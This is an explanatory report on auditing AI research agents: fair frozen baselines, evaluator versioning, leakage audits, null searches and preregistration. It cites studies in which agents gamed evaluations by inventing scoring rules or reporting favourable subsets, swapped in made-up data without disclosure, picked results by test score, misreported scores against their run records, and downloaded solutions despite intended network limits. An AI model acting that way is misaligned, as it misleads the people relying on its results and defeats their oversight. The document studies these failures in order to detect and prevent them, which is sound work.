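A baseline is frozen if the operator (the person who runs the search and the test) fixes it before the search begins. A frozen baseline is fair only if it has had as good a chance to do well as the candidate.

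### What to fix before the search

| What the operator fixes | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Code | The agent edits a library that both methods use, and the baseline gets slower or less accurate |
| Data | The candidate trains on cleaner or more recent data, and the method gets the credit |
| Tuning budget | The producer stops tuning the baseline as soon as the candidate is ahead |
| Compute | The candidate wins by training for longer or by averaging several models |
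| Seeds | The producer compares the candidate's luckiest run with an ordinary run of the baseline |
| Hardware | A different processor changes the speed or even the accuracy |
| Evaluator version | New scoring code raises or lowers one method's score |

Hardware matters in Karpathy's loop because each run has a fixed time limit, but it can also affect accuracy directly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested language models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The models always chose the most likely next token, so in theory their answers should not have changed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that accuracy on a test of 30 competition maths problems nevertheless varied by up to 9%, or about three problems. Different set-ups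 add the same numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change a word early in an answer.

To compare a baseline and a new method fairly, researchers usually run both on the same machine with the same random seeds and compare their average scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested published models on one processor type and one version of the scoring software. It used ten seeds for three small competition tests and three seeds for the other tests.

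### A six-point gain that shrinks to one

Suppose a company freezes its ticket classifier at 70% accuracy. An agent then tries 100 versions of a new design and picks the one with the best validation score. The operator scores that version on 5,000 held-out tickets, and it gets 76%. Because the tickets were held out, selection bias can't explain the gain.

The operator now gives the old design 100 trials too, with the same validation set and the same computing time per trial.

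| Method | Tuning trials | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, original settings | 0 | 70% |
| New design, best validation score | 100 | 76% |
| Old design, best validation score | 100 | 75% |

Five of the six points came from tuning, and the new design added one. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on 10% of the tickets, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/5,000), or about 0.45 points, so the remaining point is probably real. But another 100 trials might have produced a slightly better or worse version of either design, and the standard error doesn't include that variation. The operator should also set the smallest useful gain beforehand, to judge whether one point is worth having.

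The company would still get all six points by switching to the new classifier, but it could get five of them by tuning the one it has.

An equal number of trials is only a rough measure of equal effort. A trial of one method may take far more compute than a trial of the other, and a method with 12 settings needs more trials than one with three. Published defaults may also reflect years of uncounted tuning, which would favour the older method.

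### Claims that rested on weak baselines

The best evidence on unequal tuning comes from comparisons of optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* tuned all 11 of its optimisers with the same procedure, starting from settings close to those in each optimiser's own paper. For six combinations of model size and amount of training data, the researchers changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For six more combinations, they re-tuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale.

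They measured speed-up as

speed-up = (data AdamW needs to reach a given loss) / (data the new optimiser needs to reach it)

Earlier papers had mostly claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. With equal tuning, none was above 1.4 times. Raising the learning rate (the size of each update) in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a small model train almost twice as fast, so this change to the baseline alone could explain the difference. The paper on the Soap optimiser, one of the few that had tuned AdamW separately, had also made one of the most accurate claims.

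Giving every method identical settings is not a fair alternative. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using either value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

Unequal tuning can hurt the newer method too. At the largest model size, 1.2 billion parameters, the researchers predicted good settings from the smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Poor tuning might therefore partly explain why the newer optimisers had a smaller advantage at that size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports consistent gains for the same family of optimisers when their settings are transferred properly from small models to large ones.

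Physics had a similar problem before research agents arrived. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with neural networks than with standard numerical methods. They found 82 papers that made such a comparison, of which 76 claimed to win. They then checked each winning claim against two rules:

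1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so by breaking this rule one could "show" that a solver is many times faster than itself.
2. Compare with an efficient standard method for that particular equation.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. The true share may be higher, since McGreivy and Hakim passed a paper when they were unsure. They also re-ran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method beat the neural network. One claimed 24-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. Another speed-up fell from a claimed thousandfold to sevenfold, which is still a large gain. The ten were mostly well-known papers on fairly simple problems, so the same proportion may not hold across the whole field.

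### Simple methods with an agent's budget

A research agent should be compared with simpler methods given the same resources. For Karpathy's loop, the obvious comparison is a classical tuning program, which adjusts a fixed list of settings using statistical rules rather than a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested nine tuning methods on Karpathy's task, each with 24 hours of processor time and three seeds. When every method could change only the listed settings, the classical programs beat the language models. An agent that could rewrite the code came closer, but still did worse than the best classical programs, which reached a similar result about four times faster.

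*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) adapted the loop to four tabular datasets. With 50 trials each, classical tuning matched or beat the agent on three of them. This evidence is weaker because the agent had only one run per dataset.

Another simple baseline is to ask a language model for many separate programs and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared this with ShinkaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. With a budget of $20 per problem, the baseline did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. A version that based each new program on earlier ones did at least as well on six.

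The result of a comparison can depend on how researchers count the budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Papers usually give each method the same number of proposed programs, but a single proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. Counting proposals gave evolution about six times the budget of independent sampling. When the researchers gave the methods equal token budgets and removed programs that exploited the scorer, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one task, it was still 23% to 28%.

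The size of the budget also matters. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found a task where the strategy that looked worst with one run was the best with 40. An operator should therefore fix the budget at the level people will use, or report results at several levels.

### ResearchGym

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five machine learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. An agent received the rest, including the datasets, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the new one had outperformed, and had to invent a method better than the strongest older one. An agent based on GPT-5 made three runs on each task, with 12 hours and $10 per run.

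The GPT-5 agent beat the supplied baseline in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. The task in that run, explaining a model's predictions for time series, has two scores. The agent scored 31% above the baseline on one and 8% below it on the other, which averages to 11.5%. On the first score, it also beat the method that the researchers had withheld. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the win rate is out of date.

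The baseline scores came from the original papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked their set-up by restoring the withheld methods and running them, which gave scores close to the published ones. This is good evidence that the scoring works, but running the baselines as well would have been a more direct check.

The agents' behaviour is a good reason to leave this work to the operator. They often built on an idea without first reproducing the baseline. They also changed several things at once, sometimes including the evaluation, and then couldn't tell whether they were making progress. In a separate trial, Claude Code reported about 79% in both directions of an image-and-text search task, but each figure came from a different configuration that scored 0.1% in the other direction. The researchers threw the result out. For a fair comparison, all of a candidate's scores must come from the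 same version.

### Twenty baselines, reproduced first

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents 12 scientific tasks with the original code and data. In five of them, the agents gamed the evaluation severely, for example by inventing their own scoring rules or reporting only a favourable part of the test. Gaming was easier because the released code often had no clear metric or fixed data split.

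For the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues prepared 20 benchmarks from 11 fields of science. They re-ran each published baseline, and two people checked every reproduction. The agent then worked in a sealed-off computing environment (a container) that held the training data, any validation data and the baseline, but no test data. After the agent had worked for 12 hours on eight processors, a separate agent scored the saved model on the test set.

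Reproducing the baseline made a large difference on one benchmark, which involves marking out terraced fields in overhead images. The published baseline score is 57.2, but the same method scored 69.9 when reproduced, mainly because the released test set is missing images from five countries with difficult terrain. The best agent scored 73.7, a gain of 3.8 points over the reproduced baseline. Comparing it with the published score would have overstated the gain as 16.5 points.

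At least one of the four agents beat the reproduced baseline on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4%, but about half of that came from two very large gains. Its median improvement was 5.6%. Some of the small gains mean little. On an astronomy benchmark, Opus scored 83.47, which is above the reproduced baseline of 82.79 but just below the published 83.50.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether tuning alone could explain the gains. They gave Opus the same time and hardware on six benchmarks but allowed it to change only the baseline's settings. The table compares the improvement from tuning with the average improvement from four unrestricted runs.

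| Benchmark subject | Unrestricted | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical events | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DNA activity | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Dark-matter signals | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Chemical mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Power grids | 47.9% | 4.6% |

This is better evidence for research agents than the comparisons on Karpathy's task, because the unrestricted agent clearly beat tuning on most of these benchmarks. Karpathy's script may have had less room for improvement beyond its settings. On the Mars benchmark, most of the improvement came from replacing an object detector with a better-known one, which tuning could not do.

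The control doesn't show whether the comparison was fair in computing power. On a benchmark about forest carbon, Opus lowered the error by 14.7% by combining 14 models of the baseline's own type. Training them took about 49 processor-hours, compared with 4.5 for the baseline. Averaging several models usually reduces error, so a fairer baseline would have been 14 averaged copies of the original.

### A changing evaluator

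A frozen baseline needs a frozen evaluator, or its score can change even when its code stays the same. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined two public rankings of AI agents using their published records, without rerunning any agents.

One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues built partly to make such comparisons more reliable. On a benchmark about changing airline bookings, they ran nine models with two scaffolds (the programs that turn a model into an agent). One scaffold was made for this benchmark, and the other, called Generalist, was meant for any task. Generalist scored 13 points lower on the tasks that involve the booking database.

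The evaluator graded a conversation only if it formally ended, and HAL recorded ungraded conversations as failures. Generalist often sent the customer a last message and stopped, which didn't count as an ending. HAL graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the rest by the benchmark's rule, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two scaffolds closed.

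Much of that rise came from tasks where the right outcome was to leave the database unchanged, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. But the specialised scaffold had already been getting credit for such tasks. On tasks that required a change, Generalist rose from 28% to 33%.

HAL's cost figures were also wrong in many runs. They were exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so anyone who used them to match budgets would have treated some agents unfairly. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings, but the published numbers were still uncorrected in early November.

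On the other leaderboard, tau2-bench, scores moved when the maintainers improved the evaluator:

- An announced fix to the banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed the result of 77 out of 800 saved conversations, in both directions. Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places.
- On telecom tasks, the re-grading program failed to recognise one type of agent and rebuilt the test without some of the tools it needed. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings but still returned a score.

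Liu recommends publishing every score with the evaluator's version and the share of runs it graded. The operator also needs a rule for runs that produce nothing to grade. HAL counted them as failures, which penalised Generalist. Zhong and colleagues repeated such runs until they had a usable model. They acknowledge that this probably favoured Gemini, because it needed repeats on seven of the 20 benchmarks.

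### When to replace a baseline

An operator should not change the baseline during a search because a candidate is close to beating it, or because none is. There are good reasons to change it between searches, and a serious fault is a reason to stop a search and start again:

- Someone finds a bug in the baseline or the evaluator.
- A stronger method becomes available, and the claim is that the candidate beats the best one known.
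- The data or the hardware no longer resemble those in real use.
- The last search produced a better method, which is now the one to beat.

When the winner of one search becomes the baseline for the next, the operator should first measure it on fresh data. If it won with a lucky 78% and its true accuracy is 75%, later candidates will have to beat a score that is three points too high. It also helps to keep the original baseline for comparison, because three reported gains of two points don't always add up to a six-point improvement.

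After any change that can affect scores, the operator has to score the old and new candidates again under the same conditions. Suppose candidate A scored 76% with an evaluator that counted "Urgent" with a capital letter as wrong. The operator fixes this, and candidate B scores 78% with the fixed evaluator. Because A sometimes wrote capitals, its score rises to 79% when it is scored again, one point above B. Adding a fixed number of points to the old scores would not make them comparable, because a fix can help one method much more than another. In HAL's case, complete grading raised Generalist's score by 13 points and hardly affected its rival's.

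If only the scoring rule has changed, the operator can usually re-grade the saved outputs, which takes little compute. If the change affects what a method sees or does, such as the wording of the tasks or the available tools, the operator has to run both methods again. Re-grading also needs to be checked, which the operator can do by first re-grading a saved run that the change should not affect and confirming that its score stays the same. Liu traced the telecom error with a check like this, in which a similar file from an agent that the program did recognise kept its original score.

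## How is a leakage audit done, and what does it miss?

A candidate method can beat a fair, frozen baseline because it had access to the test answers. A leakage audit checks the data, code and run records for that access. Experiments on two AI research systems show that auditors need more than the finished paper.

### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, leakage, reporting only a flattering metric, and picking results by their test scores. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could know it from training.

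They tested for leakage by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, a method other auditors could copy. A model that hasn't seen those labels can't predict which ones are wrong, so it should score at most about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it made up, rather than training on the test labels, and its papers did not always mention the replacement. The test can therefore show that a score is impossible but not why, and it misses leaks too small to raise the score above the expected maximum.

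Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list. The AI Scientist v2 tended to choose easy benchmarks when it could see the best published scores. Neither system selected metrics to make its results look better, though both made arbitrary choices.

The evidence of selection by test score was much clearer. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the worst experiment in training and validation had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory 10%. With the original scores, they picked that experiment 0% and 1% of the time, respectively.

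Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for the four failures, first giving it only the paper, then adding the logs and code. The last two columns cover the audits that included logs and code.

| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, logs and code too | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
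| Flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

Leakage detection improved most, but the researchers had created the leaks by hand, editing the code to include the test set in the training data. Natural leaks may be harder to spot. Also, half of the projects in the test were flawed. If only 100 of 1,000 projects had leakage, an auditor with the same error rates would flag 83 of them along with 198 sound ones, so about 70% of the flagged projects would be sound. Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one used here, would probably do better, but a person should still check what they flag.

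### Tracing where the inputs came from

An audit starts with a list of every dataset, file, feature and pretrained model that the candidate used, and where each came from. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that added 80 examples to its 200 training examples and raised its validation accuracy from 71.67% to 75.00%. Tracing the additions showed that eight were altered copies of validation records. Both percentages would fit a validation set of 60 records. If that was its size, the gain was two extra correct answers, which eight leaked records could easily explain. The agent disclosed the leak and went back to the baseline.

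For a feature, the auditor also has to ask when its value became known. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, automated this question for agents that predict whether a hospital patient will die during their stay. Each feature has an availability label A, which is 1 if the value exists at the time of the prediction and 0 if it arrives later. A feature computed from others takes the lowest label among its sources:

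A(derived) = min( A(source 1), A(source 2), … )

A risk score built from age (1) and length of stay (0) gets 0, because nobody knows the length of stay on admission. A computed feature with no listed sources also gets 0.

The availability check works much better than searching for suspicious feature names. A name filter found the leaking features in all ten test runs, but in none after the researchers renamed them, for example from "length of stay" to "severity index". The availability check still found them in all ten runs.

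Tracing fails if the records of origin are false. When Bao and colleagues gave a leaking feature a made-up list of clean sources, the feature passed. Tracing also can't show what a pretrained model has memorised.

### Searching for duplicates and shared sources

The auditor next looks for exact copies of test items in the training data, then for close copies. Text searches can miss reworded copies and raise many false alarms. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a deliberately oversensitive search for leaked evaluation material produced 348 hits in seven tasks, and human readers judged that none was a real leak. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had invented.

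The split can also leak without any copied rows. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), each target covered 20 days, so two targets that start five days apart share 15 of them. Agents that held out random periods tested on periods whose neighbours were in the training data. In 26 of 28 such runs, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it achieved. When the instructions prescribed a gap between training and validation periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high.

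Several agents noticed the overlap on their own. In one group of tasks, Claude Sonnet held out random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in 5 and Fable in none.

An auditor can find a shared source only if the data record it. If someone has removed the customer names from a set of support tickets, the auditor may be unable to tell that the same customer wrote tickets in both the training set and the test set.

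### Reading the code

The auditor follows the test data through the code, from the line that loads them to the line that computes the final score, and notes every step in between that uses them. Typical problems are choosing features on all the data, including the test data, and using test scores to decide when to stop training.

Some contact does little harm. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) puts steps that use the test inputs but not the test labels in a separate class, such as filling in missing values with an average over all rows. It measures the effect of each leak by running a leaky and a clean version of the same program on the same split:

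Δ = AUROC with the leak − AUROC without it

Using the same split for both prevents chance differences between splits from affecting the comparison. But a small Δ can be misleading if the task is easy. On four of the paper's datasets, the clean programs already had an AUROC above 0.98, so no leak could add more than 0.02.

Reading the code does not reveal contamination that happened before the code loaded the data. If the hospital's export program averaged a patient's blood pressure over the entire stay, that feature contains information from after the time of prediction, even if the agent's code is flawless. The auditor also has to confirm that the code they read is the code that ran.

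### Removing suspicious features

If a feature looks suspicious, the auditor can remove it, then refit and rescore the same program. When Bao and colleagues did this on artificial hospital records, one agent's AUPRC fell from 0.45 to 0.27. AUPRC measures how well a model finds rare cases without too many false alarms.

An auditor who looks only at AUROC might overlook such a leak. Leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07 on 430,731 real admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database in which 2% of patients died.

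If the score drops when the auditor removes a feature, the candidate relied on that feature, but removing a legitimate feature would lower the score too. Whether the feature was legitimate depends on its origin. A stable score doesn't rule out leakage either, because another feature may contain the same information. For example, if the auditor removes length of stay but leaves the number of daily blood tests, the model can still infer length of stay from the number of tests.

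The refitted score is also a poor estimate of what a search on data without the leak would have achieved, because the agent chose the program to suit the leaky data. On the artificial records, the refitted program scored 0.27, while a logistic regression without any leaking features scored 0.33.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the inputs, so the best score from a search on the shuffled data shows how high the search can score by luck. *EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes such null searches in a system that looks for formulas to predict market returns. A language model generates ideas, and a conventional genetic program combines and mutates formulas, keeping those that score well.

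After a search of T trials, the system runs B null searches of T trials each. It compares the best real score with the best score from each null search:

p = (1 + number of null searches whose best score is at least the best real score) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the real search as one possible outcome of the shuffling, so p can never be zero.

Suppose an agent tries 150 programs for predicting which customers will complain again. The test has 200 customers, half of whom complained again, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The auditor then runs 19 null searches of 150 trials each. The counts in the table are about what we would expect if the programs' mistakes were unrelated.

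| Best real score | Chance that one guessing program does as well | Null searches that do as well | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 1.4% | 17 of 19 | 0.90 |
| 62% | 0.04% | 1 of 19 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 0.002% | 0 of 19 | 0.05 |

A score of 58% would be impressive for a single program chosen in advance, but a search of 150 trials usually finds a program that scores at least that well even when the data are pure noise.

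The comparison is valid only if T counts every trial the agent ran. If the agent ran 150 trials but recorded only 50, the null searches run too few trials and the real score looks too good. An agent may also stop early when it finds no signal, so the auditor has to make sure each null search runs all T trials.

Besides selection bias, null searches can reveal several kinds of leakage. An agent that reads the test labels will still score highly when those labels are shuffled, and so will one that chooses features using all the data. An evaluator that gives everything a perfect score will do so in the null searches too.

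But shuffling can hide a leak caused by duplicates. If the auditor shuffles the labels row by row, two copies of a ticket may no longer share a label, so a program that looks up copies scores at chance in the null search. Its score on the real labels then looks like genuine learning. The auditor can avoid this by giving all copies of a ticket the same new label, but only after finding the copies. Shuffling also hides a leak from a feature recorded after the outcome, because it breaks the feature's link with the label.

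Yang and colleagues shuffle their market data in blocks of time for a related reason. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so shuffling single days would make the null data unrealistically easy to beat.

A low p-value also shows only that the candidate is better than noise. An old ticket classifier with 70% accuracy would pass easily, so passing doesn't show that a new one is an improvement. Yang and colleagues partly address this with another check, which removes what known factors explain and then tests the candidate on what is left.

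Their main results include no p-values from the null searches, so it is hard to tell how much those searches helped. The closest evidence is an experiment on cryptocurrency data in which they removed the entire outer loop that audits each search and adjusts the next. The information ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 3.71 to 0.75. But the test covered only ten weeks. The standard error of an annual information ratio is about 1/√(years of data), or 2.3 here, so the drop could well be due to chance.

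The main obstacle for research agents is the amount of computation required. Reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 null searches, which for an overnight search means 19 more nights on the same machine. Yang and colleagues can repeat their formula search with less computation because the genetic program does most of the searching, with only 50 calls to a language model in 22 hours.

The same idea works for conclusions. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), 100 times with the real data and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column. They concluded that a "yes" was not well supported for six of the 11 datasets, but in five of those six the agent's average answer on the real data was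 already "no". In the sixth, the average was 55.8, a weak "yes", but the answers overlapped too much with those on the shuffled data. Someone who ran the agent only once on that dataset might have accepted a "yes".

### Running the method again in a clean environment

The auditor runs the candidate method on a fresh machine that has only the permitted inputs. If the score drops sharply, the method depended on something else, such as a cached file, a website or another agent's notes.

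An auditor has to test whether agents are cut off from the network, because the settings file may be wrong. The tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026) come from scientific software, and network access was listed as off in their settings files. But 19 set-up scripts had switched it on. Across 5,314 trials, agents issued 455 commands aimed at the original software's online sources. At least 21 downloads succeeded, 13 of them in trials that were counted as solved. The developers have since limited network access during tasks to approved addresses, and now void any trial with a confirmed download.

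A clean re-run can't detect leaks inside the permitted inputs. If the training file contains copies of test items, the re-run will use them too and reproduce the inflated score.

### Reading the run records

Run records show which candidates the agent tried, which files and web pages it opened, and how many test scores it saw. They often contradict the agent's own account. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) counted 484 discrepancies between the agents' reports and their run records, across eight agents and 100 research tasks.

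The records are usually too long for people to read in full, and samples miss rare events. If the 21 downloads in *ScienceIDE* came from 21 different trials, a random sample of 100 trials would contain none of them about two times in three. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, therefore uses several language models to screen the records, and people check what the models flag. It deliberately made the models oversensitive at first, then refined their instructions after each check. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating.

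*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that an automated detector can follow its rule correctly and still give misleading results. For example, a rule that flags every use of the test file would also flag the permitted final scoring.

An audit also depends on the quality of the records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves checkpoints and the origin of each result. Its developers had language models check 50 claims each from this system and two others, and the models were most accurate with this system's records.

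Run records can't show what the agent did outside the logged environment.

### Did LeakBench repair the method or teach it to pass?

An audit can also send its findings back to the agent. LeakBench does this with six checks, and a model is invalid if it fails either of the two marked "fatal".

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Separate patients (fatal) | No patient is in both the training and test data |
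| Prediction time (fatal) | Every feature is known when the model makes its prediction |
| Calibration | Predicted risks match actual death rates, and the agent reports checking this |
| Hospitals | The agent evaluates hospitals separately instead of only pooling them |
| Unfamiliar cases | The model doesn't issue unreliable risks for diagnosis codes it has never seen |
| Net benefit | Acting on the predictions beats treating everyone and treating nobody |

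In the main feedback experiment, an agent based on a DeepSeek model first passed half of the six checks. After the checker listed the leaking features and the other required fixes, the agent passed all six. On a sealed test, its AUPRC was 0.269, compared with 0.261 for a model the researchers built by hand.

The agent did remove the leak, by deleting the features responsible. But Bao and colleagues call this "close to direct rule execution", and a simple program that deletes every flagged feature and refits the model also removed the leak. The rise to 1.00 is therefore not evidence that the agent understood the problem. The hospital check is even easier to pass because it covers only the evaluation procedure that the agent declares. An agent can pass it without improving the model's performance at any hospital.

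In a smaller experiment with another model, the checker stated the rule about prediction time without naming any feature. The agent found and removed all three leaking features in each of three runs, whereas a bare warning never worked. This is better evidence that an agent can apply the principle. However, AUPRC was lower than when the checker named the features (0.226 versus 0.261), because the agent also deleted some valid features. Testing whether the agent had learned anything lasting would require giving it a new dataset without feedback.

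Clear instructions may be enough to keep current models from using leaking features. When Bao and colleagues asked only for the highest AUROC, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used leaking features in all ten runs. Neither used them in any of its ten runs when the instructions said to predict at admission, so these agents seem to have leaked because they had not been told when the prediction would be made. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaking features with and without that instruction, but it had only three runs in each condition.

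The checker made no errors on 90 labelled cases, but these tested the kinds of leak it was designed for. Independent experts have not yet validated its rules. Besides false lists of sources, it can miss averages that the agent's code computes over all patients, and mistakes about when the outcome was recorded. An agent that optimised against the checker for long enough would be rewarded for finding these kinds of leak. Bao and colleagues report the six results separately, without an overall score, to avoid giving agents a single number to optimise.

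### Who chooses the auditor?

A producer who hires the auditor can also commission several audits and publish only the most favourable. Suppose each auditor has an 83% chance of detecting a leak, the rate Luo and colleagues measured for audits with logs and code. If the producer commissions three independent audits of a leaky method, the chance that at least one misses the leak is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Having a journal or customer choose the auditor is safer, as is requiring the producer to publish every audit it commissioned.

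An auditing model may share training data and blind spots with the model that produced the result. If both have memorised a benchmark, the auditor may not flag a solution that relies on it. In Anthropic's August study, the code monitor was the same model as the agents. Zhong and colleagues' auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was from the same family as two of their four agents, so they tested it alongside models from OpenAI and Google. All three flagged each of five known cases of severe gaming. People also agreed with the auditor's verdict on 15 reports from the main experiments.

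These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Catching five out of five is compatible with missing up to 45% of such cases, and 15 agreements out of 15 are compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The three models may also share blind spots, since AI companies train their models on much of the same public text.

The tools used in a leakage audit also need testing. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, built a program to detect when a model reproduces a benchmark's solution from memory. Before relying on the program, they checked it against human labels, and it failed the check. For one of the two models they examined, both cases it flagged in this comparison were false alarms. They therefore drew no conclusion about whether contamination had inflated the scores.

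Outsiders can check an audit only if they can see the evidence. CAISI advises evaluators to share their transcripts, the full records of what each agent did. After someone discovered that agents could find solutions to SWE-bench tasks in the projects' version history, outsiders could use the published transcripts to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the benchmark without internet access, while its own runs had it.

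Publishing transcripts can reveal test items, which may then end up in the training data of later models. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and holding out the rest. Evaluators who can't release any, perhaps because of trade secrets, can still describe how they configured the runs and reviewed the transcripts. Outsiders can then judge whether the procedure was reasonable, but they have to trust the evaluator's report of the findings.

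## What makes an audit of a candidate method sound?

An auditor can use every technique in the previous section and still reach a worthless verdict if the steps come in the wrong order. If someone opens the held-out test before the search ends, the agent can fit later candidates to it. If the producer sets the minimum gain required for success after seeing the result, almost any result can count as a success.

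### The order of a sound audit

1. Register the plan. Before the search, the operator records the claim, the frozen baseline, the smallest useful gain, the statistical test and the rule for stopping the search.
2. Run the search. The agent can use the training data and validation scores as it likes, and the system logs every trial.
3. Freeze the candidate. The operator selects one candidate by the registered rule and fixes its code, weights and settings.
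4. Audit for leakage. If the auditor finds a serious leak, the process ends here and the held-out test stays sealed.
5. Open the held-out test once. The operator scores the candidate and the baseline on the same items.
6. Report every attempt, including crashed trials, earlier searches and abandoned audits.

Registration matters most when another attempt takes almost no effort. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked a version to support either conclusion. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their prompts, models and tests in advance, and disclose how many versions they tried before registering. The proposal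 is for behavioural experiments, but an operator who tried 15 search set-ups before settling on one should also disclose that number.

A registration also needs a date that outsiders can check. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers fixed their hypotheses, margins and stopping rules before they opened the sealed test rows. They also recorded a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. But they acknowledge that only their private repository records when they froze the plan. Outsiders can therefore use the hash to check that a copy is unaltered, but not that the plan came before the results.

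The last step requires records that nobody can rewrite later. In the system described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the research agent can add to its records but can't change existing entries. It records each plan before running the experiments and marks each claim as exploratory or not, so a reader can see which ideas came after the data.

A leakage audit and a held-out test catch different problems. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 36 chemistry prediction tasks by changing the features, the model or the training data, but only one of the three in any trial. The researchers then froze the best version of each, retrained it and scored it once on test labels that the search had never read. On one group of tasks, the best model change improved validation results by 4.1% but test results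 by only 0.3%, probably because the search had picked a version that did well in validation by luck. On another group, extra training data improved validation results by 2.2% but worsened test results by 1.9%. An automatic filter had already checked the extra data and rejected files that contained 64% to 89% of the test molecules. The data that passed had no obvious leaks but still made the predictions worse, probably because they came from a different distribution.

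### Held-out results that never return to the search

In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed most of this order. Their agents looked for ways to make a coding agent cheaper to run by changing its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages what it reads. The search began with 152 ideas and used 535 practice environments. Before the search started, the researchers fixed how they would measure capability and efficiency, and how much loss of capability they would tolerate. The searching agents could not change any of these.

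EdgeBench was a separate benchmark reserved for frozen candidates. Any candidate that failed there was rejected rather than sent back for repair. Repairing candidates based on their EdgeBench results would have turned the benchmark into a validation set, as happened to the test set in Anthropic's April study.

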